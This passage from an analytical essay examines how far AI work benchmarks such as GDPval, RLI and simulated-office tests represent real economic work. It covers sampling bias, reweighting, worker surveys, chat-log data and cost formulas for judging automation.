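More promising traits include whether the result is text or a 3D model, whether the instructions are complete, and whether the work requires colleagues or internal systems. Researchers would have to record these traits for both the benchmark and the reference sample.

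To check whether the chosen traits are enough, Wu suggests picking another variable that resembles the outcome and is available in both samples, then testing whether the traits predict it in the same way in each. For recent work, the variable could be whether the person used AI. If freelancers used AI for 60% of spreadsheet projects and employees in the same occupation used it for 30% of spreadsheet tasks, the two sets of tasks probably still differ in ways that matter for AI. The gap might instead arise because employers forbid AI more often than freelancers' clients do, so the researchers would need to ask about that too.

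## Which other samples of work can fill the gaps

Reweighting can't add customer service or teamwork to a benchmark that has none, so researchers have to sample that work elsewhere. They can start from official lists of occupations, build simulated offices, or ask workers what they do at work. All three methods cover work that never appears on Upwork, but each has its own biases.

### GDPval's 44 occupations

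Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used US government statistics instead of a marketplace to choose the kinds of work in their benchmark, *GDPval*. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked up to five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. A language model labeled each of an occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

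People in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of US wages, compared with 0.03% for Upwork. But GDPval tests only part of their work. For registered nurses, who are on the list, it can include a written report but not a ward round. An occupation whose tasks are 55% digital cannot be included at all.

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and asked them to turn their own work into tests. Each test has a request, usually some files, and the professional's finished result. There are 1,320 tests, at least 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

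This solves the sampling problem for occupations, but not for the tasks within them. The official list of occupations is complete and the selection rule is public, so anyone can see which occupations are missing. Researchers can also reweight the occupations by pay without a crosswalk. The tasks within each occupation are a non-probability sample, because the professionals decided what to contribute. Reviewers rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but a typical task isn't the same as a randomly chosen one. People who are asked for typical tasks may leave out the minor, irregular work that a random sample would include.

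GDPval also shares several of RLI's gaps. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal information, a company's own software or communication with other people. The requests contain the full context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length. Adding GDPval to RLI would therefore cover many more occupations but capture very little of what makes work inside firms different.

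The wording used to describe GDPval's tasks has become more careful. The 2025 abstract used "real-world economically valuable tasks", while the 2026 conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues has "knowledge-work tasks". Epoch AI uses an even better description, "well-specified tasks drawn from selected real-world occupations".

### GPT-5.5's 85% and 6%

GDPval and RLI both ask whether AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, yet their scores are extremely far apart.

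| Model | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The newer GDPval figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which also gives 80.3% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the models immediately before and after it, scored 4.2% and 8.3% on RLI. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 84 times as high on GDPval as on RLI. GPT-5's odds were 14 times as high on UpBench as on RLI.

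Task length is an obvious suspect. The median GDPval task takes a professional 5 hours, compared with 11.5 for RLI, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on longer tasks. But models do no better on RLI's short projects than on its long ones, so a version of RLI with GDPval's task lengths would have about the same score. (The lengths are also rather soft. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the same 220 tasks, less than half the original estimate.)

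Differences in grading explain at most part of the gap. GDPval's graders work in the relevant occupation and typically spent over an hour on each comparison, while RLI's evaluators spent 11 minutes. Even so, two GDPval graders agreed only 71% of the time. If graders make independent mistakes and err equally often in both directions, each is wrong about 18% of the time. A model that truly matched the professionals on 6% of tasks would then score about 22%, far below 85%.

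GDPval's standard doesn't seem to be lower than RLI's either. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. RLI's evaluators ask whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and GPT-5 might have scored higher on GDPval by that test.

That leaves the kind of work, which is probably the main cause. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation, whereas RLI has a lot of video, animation and 3D modeling. Some GDPval tasks involve video, audio or design files, so OpenAI could check this by publishing GPT-5.5's results on those tasks alone. If the model did badly on them, the type of output would matter more than whether the work came from a freelancer or an employee.

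In this comparison, well-specified office documents appear to be much easier for AI than platform work. This undermines the assumption that work outside the platforms is no easier for AI, which is one of the assumptions that would narrow the bounds on how much of the economy's work AI can do.

The two benchmarks agree more on which model is best. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA that rates models by comparing their results with each other. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* lists Fable 5 at 1932, Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769, the same order as on RLI. If these ratings work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would beat Opus 4.8 in 56% of comparisons, whereas on RLI it succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8. With the newer Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, even the order differs between the two tests.

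### More occupations, or only the valuable ones

*Joules-to-GDP* presents GDPWorks, a later attempt to extend GDPval with 83 tasks that Snorkel AI created in 36 occupations missing from the original, such as purchasing managers and environmental scientists. These tasks are longer than GDPval's, with a median of 4 hours, and typically come with six files instead of one. They bring the total to 80 of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated wages. *Joules-to-GDP* states that GDPWorks isn't weighted to match GDP.

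In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think the whole approach is wrong. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay for themselves, so they chose 11 such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. When the benchmark launched, the best model scored 12%. A later update, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), criticizes GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by share of GDP or from O\*NET.

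This is a reasonable way to choose tasks for comparing the strongest models, because a hard test separates them better than one on which they all score above 80%. But the results apply to a different target population. Neither GDPx's 12% nor GDPval's 85% is an estimate of how much of the economy's work AI can do.

### Imitation offices

Some benchmarks are designed to recreate the workplace setting that both GDPval and RLI leave out. TheAgentCompany, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released in 2024, simulates a small software firm with shared files, a code repository and a chat system. Language models play the colleagues, and an agent may have to ask one of them for information before it can finish a task. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, took a similar approach in APEX-Agents, for which bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote tasks around folders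 of project files.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists many of these tests, including its own versions of APEX-Agents and of EnterpriseOps-Gym, which comes from the business software company ServiceNow. Anthropic publishes scores for two others alongside its RLI results: AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and AA-Briefcase, which tests knowledge work.

| Model | RLI | AutomationBench | AA-Briefcase |
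|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 31.4% | 61.5% |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 42.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 41.4% | 52.0% |

(The AA-Briefcase figures are scores against a rubric, so they can't be read as the share of tasks completed.)

Fable 5.2 improved on its predecessor by 23 points on RLI and 20 on AutomationBench. This is some evidence that the recent jump extends beyond freelance commissions, although it was less evident on Epoch AI's real office tasks, and the gain on AA-Briefcase was only 5 points. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday knowledge work.

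A simulated office lets researchers test work that requires access to internal systems and contact with colleagues, without exposing anyone's real data. But its sampling problem is worse than RLI's. RLI's projects had some chance of selection, even if nobody knows what it was. The tasks in a simulated office are invented from the builders' idea of office work, not drawn from a population, so no weighting can make them represent a known share of real office work.

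Simulated firms are likely to overstate agents' abilities in some ways and understate them in others. Simulated colleagues answer promptly and have no conflicts with other departments, which makes the work easier. Automatic grading favors tasks that leave a clear trace in a database, such as changing a customer's address. On the other hand, an agent starts with no knowledge of the simulated firm, while a real employer could adapt one to its own procedures.

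Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) suggests that adaptation can matter a lot. Noeri, which sells such adaptation, specialized an inexpensive model with public weights for EnterpriseOps-Gym. The adapted model fully completed 50.4% of tasks, compared with 35.8% for Opus 5.5 and 22.0% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and cost about two cents per task. Noeri says the gains hold on tasks that were new to the model, but those tasks come from the same simulated systems, and a real firm's work is probably less regular.

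### What workers say they do

A survey of workers can reach plumbers, cashiers and managers as easily as programmers. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. O\*NET lists too many activities to ask each person about, so the researchers first asked for each person's occupation. They then showed workers the ten most important O\*NET activities for that occupation and asked which they regularly did and which they used generative AI for. Workers picked 4.7 activities on average.

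The survey is itself a non-probability sample, because people choose to join the online panel. Bick and colleagues weighted the results to match official figures on age, education, occupation and other traits. The results also came close to official figures on traits they hadn't used in the sampling or weighting, such as earnings and industry. No platform benchmark has passed a check nearly as good. Still, people who answer online surveys may use AI more or less than everyone else.

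Bick and colleagues describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. But for every activity, at most 70% of the people who do it use AI.

This measures whether people use AI, not whether AI can do their work. A manager who rewrites half of a chatbot's first draft still counts as a user. If an employer bans chatbots, its payroll clerk counts as a non-user even if AI could run the entire payroll. Clerical workers use AI less than researchers had predicted from their tasks, and Bick and colleagues think privacy and compliance rules may be part of the reason.

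For benchmarks, the survey is most valuable as a record of which activities people do at all. Researchers could group benchmark tasks by activity and weight them by the survey's shares. This would also show which activities a benchmark is missing. Directing an organization's operations, for example, has the largest share of AI use in the survey and is part of the occupations of 43% of US workers. RLI excludes project management, so it provides very little evidence about such work.

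### Chat logs and the editing problem

AI companies have far more data on AI use than any survey could collect. They take a sample of conversations, have a model match each one with an O\*NET activity, and publish each activity's share of the conversations. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with these data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and found little agreement. Across 332 activities, the survey's shares correlated at 0.11 with OpenAI's, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's.

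One activity, "Edit written materials or documents", makes up 15.1% of OpenAI's sample, although only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. Many people in other occupations also edit, but when a lawyer edits a contract, for example, O\*NET counts the editing as part of drafting legal documents. A classifier given only the text of the chat can't identify the user as a lawyer, so it assigns the generic label. Weighting by these shares would therefore give editors far too much influence and lawyers too little.

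Even perfect labels wouldn't turn chat shares into weights. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about an activity as

chats = *ω* × *a* × *n*

where *ω* is the activity's share of work, *a* is the share of that work for which people use AI, and *n* is the number of chats each use takes. Suppose scheduling and debugging each make up 5% of work and people use AI for 40% of both. If scheduling takes one message and debugging takes ten, debugging will look ten times as important in the logs.

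Samples of work messages are more useful when the user's occupation is known. In July 2026 OpenAI reported on more than 800,000 work messages from people in eight occupational groups who had stated their role. It classed 61.5% of the messages as generic work, 21.8% as typical of the person's own occupation, and 16.8% as typical of a different one. Designers, for example, often asked for help with marketing or engineering. A benchmark that weights tasks by official job descriptions will therefore differ from what people actually do, and OpenAI warns similarly about measures that use fixed task lists.

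Usage logs could also provide tasks for a benchmark, especially now that people hand over whole assignments. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task worth more than eight hours of an expert's time rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* says that Codex produced 64% of the output from Codex and ChatGPT among enterprise customers by June, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. (Long tasks use many more tokens, so this doesn't mean that 64% of the work was delegated.)

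An agent would tend to score too high on a benchmark drawn from these logs and too low on one drawn from new Upwork posts. Clients stop posting work once AI can do it, and much of that work presumably moves into the logs. Users also stop asking AI to do tasks it always fails at. Neither benchmark would include the payroll clerk's work.

### A random sample of working hours

None of these sources is a random sample of work, but researchers could collect one. They could use the survey of randomly chosen workers required for inverse-probability weighting to ask each person about a random half-hour from the last working week and the larger task it belonged to.

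A ten-hour task is ten times as likely as a one-hour task to include a randomly chosen half-hour. The sample therefore automatically weights tasks by the hours they take, as most claims about the economy require. Researchers who wanted to count tasks instead could divide each task's weight by its length.

Most of the answers would never become tests. The researchers could count tasks like fitting a pipe or lifting a patient as failures for a software agent without an experiment. From the remaining tasks, they would draw a random subsample, collect the instructions, files and human results, and give the same work to an AI. Because the subsample is random, they would know the inverse-probability weights rather than have to estimate them.

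Tests like these would be expensive, so it makes sense to use existing platform projects as well. Statisticians call this combination of sources *multiple-frame estimation*, and H. O. Hartley published the standard method in 1962. A health survey, for instance, might combine a random sample of households with a clinic's patient list, because the household sample represents the whole population but includes very few people with a rare disease.

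Divide all working hours into in-person work (1), remote work that doesn't resemble platform projects (2) and remote work that does (3). The estimate is

*P* = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + *W*₃ × [*θp*₃ + (1 − *θ*)*q*₃]

*W* is each group's share of hours and *p* is AI's success rate on tasks from the worker sample. *q*₃ is its success rate on platform projects. *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that decides how much to trust each source for the third group. The most precise choice is

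*θ* = *v*(*q*₃) / [*v*(*p*₃) + *v*(*q*₃)]

where *v* is the variance of each rate, roughly rate × (1 − rate) / number of tests. The source with more tests usually gets more weight.

In this example, the RLI row uses Fable 5.2's real result and the shares of hours follow the earlier illustration, but the results from the worker sample are invented.

| Work | Share of hours | Source of tests | Successes | Rate |
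|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person | 63% | None needed | – | 0% |
| Other remote | 17% | Worker sample | 45 of 150 | 30% |
| Platform-like | 20% | Worker sample | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Platform-like | (same 20%) | RLI | 99 of 240 | 41% |

The formula gives *θ* = 0.17, so the combined rate for platform-like work is about 43%. The estimate for all work is then 0.17 × 30% + 0.20 × 43%, or about 14%. If 2,000 workers answered the survey, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. Without the RLI projects, the estimate would be 15% and the margin of error would be about 3 points.

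The extra precision, however, depends on assuming that an employee's self-contained task is as hard for AI as a freelancer's. Hartley's method combines two samples only for work that both frames contain, which here means actual marketplace projects, a tiny fraction of the economy. We need the assumption to apply RLI's score to 20% of all hours. In the example, the two rates differ by 9 points. If that difference were real, adding RLI would lower the final estimate by about 1.5 points and cancel out the gain in precision.

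This design can at least test the assumption, which RLI alone can't. But with only 50 employee tasks, the margin of error on the 9-point difference is about 15 points, so the difference could easily be luck. Researchers would need roughly 250 employee tasks to be reasonably sure that a difference of that size was real, and with that many they would hardly need the platform projects.

### Money, secrets and half-finished tasks

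Cost probably isn't the main obstacle. Bick and colleagues paid $5.50 per completed survey, so 2,000 surveys would cost $11,000, although a true random sample of the population would cost several times more. Patwardhan and colleagues value the human work on an average GDPval task at $361 and one expert review at $86. At those prices, redoing 200 employees' tasks would cost about $72,000, and three reviews of each would add about $52,000 for every model tested. A large AI company or a statistics office could afford that.

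Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a hospital can't hand over a patient's notes and a bank won't share a plan to buy a competitor. If only employers who are relaxed about confidentiality agreed to take part, the sample would no longer be random, even if the employers were first chosen at random. Researchers could replace the names in the files with fictional ones, but this doesn't help when a task depends on the whole history of a customer account. A better option would be to run the agent inside the employer's own systems and share only the test results.

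Some employers would still refuse, but the researchers could calculate worst-case bounds by assuming that AI would fail all of the missing tasks or succeed on all of them. If 30% of the "other remote" tasks were unavailable and AI succeeded on 30% of the rest, its true success rate for the group would be between 21% and 51%. This would add another 5 points of uncertainty to the estimate for the whole economy, which is large compared with a sampling margin of 2 points but far smaller than the 80-point range for platform data without assumptions.

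The random half-hour might be hard to grade because it could fall in the middle of a task, such as a budget meeting or a contract negotiation in its third week. Researchers could test the complete task, but they can't repeat a negotiation with an AI in the employee's place. They would have to either simulate it or count it as untestable, and publish the number of untestable hours.

Benchmarks should also include graded human work, because some ordinary office reports contain mistakes. If a second employee redid each task and the graders preferred the original half the time, an AI that matched the original in 45% of cases would be about as good as a colleague.

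### From a success rate to economic effects

Even if researchers did all this and had a representative success rate, it wouldn't tell them how many jobs or how much money was at stake. For example, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks, which come from 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. It would be a mistake to multiply these figures and conclude that AI could replace $2.5 trillion of labor, because that ignores the untested parts of those occupations and the cost of using the AI.

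Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the cost of letting AI try a task, having an expert check the result, and redoing the work if it isn't good enough:

expected cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

*M* is the cost of running the model, *R* is the cost of the review, *w* is the model's success rate and *H* is the cost of the professional's work. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional if you compare only *M* with *H*. It was only 1.18 times cheaper after adding $86 for each review and the cost of having a professional redo the 61% of tasks that failed.

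With GPT-5.5's 84.9% and a similarly small *M*, the same formula makes AI about two and a half times cheaper. Even a perfect model couldn't get past about four times, because of the reviews. (The calculation leaves out the cost of checking human work, which makes AI look worse, and the cost of disastrous mistakes, which makes it look better. Experts judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic.)

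AI saves money only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*) / *H*. For a $200 freelance project that costs $60 in computing and $30 to check, the threshold is 45%. Those costs are hypothetical but not unreasonable, since the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5. A client who tried a model with a 41.3% success rate on every such project would spend an average of $207 per project, including $200 for a freelancer each time the model failed. The client could spend less by using AI only on projects it is likely to get right.

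Companies also have to start using the AI. Bick and colleagues express the overall productivity gain as

gain = Σ *ω* × *a* × *g*

where *g* is the gain when someone uses AI for an activity, and *ω* and *a* are again its share of work and the rate of use. If an activity makes up 10% of work, 45% of people use AI for it, and it makes them 20% more productive, the economy gains 0.9%. A benchmark mostly provides evidence about *g*.

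Better benchmark scores don't reliably raise use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business departments tended to increase their use of the strongest models faster where GDPval scores for their kind of work improved more. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), and with so few departments it could be chance. Individual habits seem to matter more. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the activity someone was doing explained 11% of the variation in whether they used AI for it, and adding who the person was raised this to 44%.

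Firms also take time to reorganize. OpenAI's chief economist makes this point in the foreword to Richmond's *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026) and warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. TechInformed describes a working paper by researchers at the Census Bureau and the University of Maryland on how firms use AI. Of the firms that reported any effect on workers' tasks, 66% said AI only helped people with their tasks.

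Finally, tasks combine into jobs. Changing an insurance premium might take five steps, all of which must be right. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would score 90% on a benchmark that tested the steps separately, but it would get the whole change right only 59% of the time.

Even if AI reliably automates some tasks, it doesn't necessarily eliminate a matching number of jobs. In the earlier invented example, AI could do 29% of the insurance programmer's hours. An insurer with one programmer would still need that programmer for the other 71%. An insurer with ten might manage with about seven, or it might keep all ten and use the extra time to fix long-standing customer complaints.
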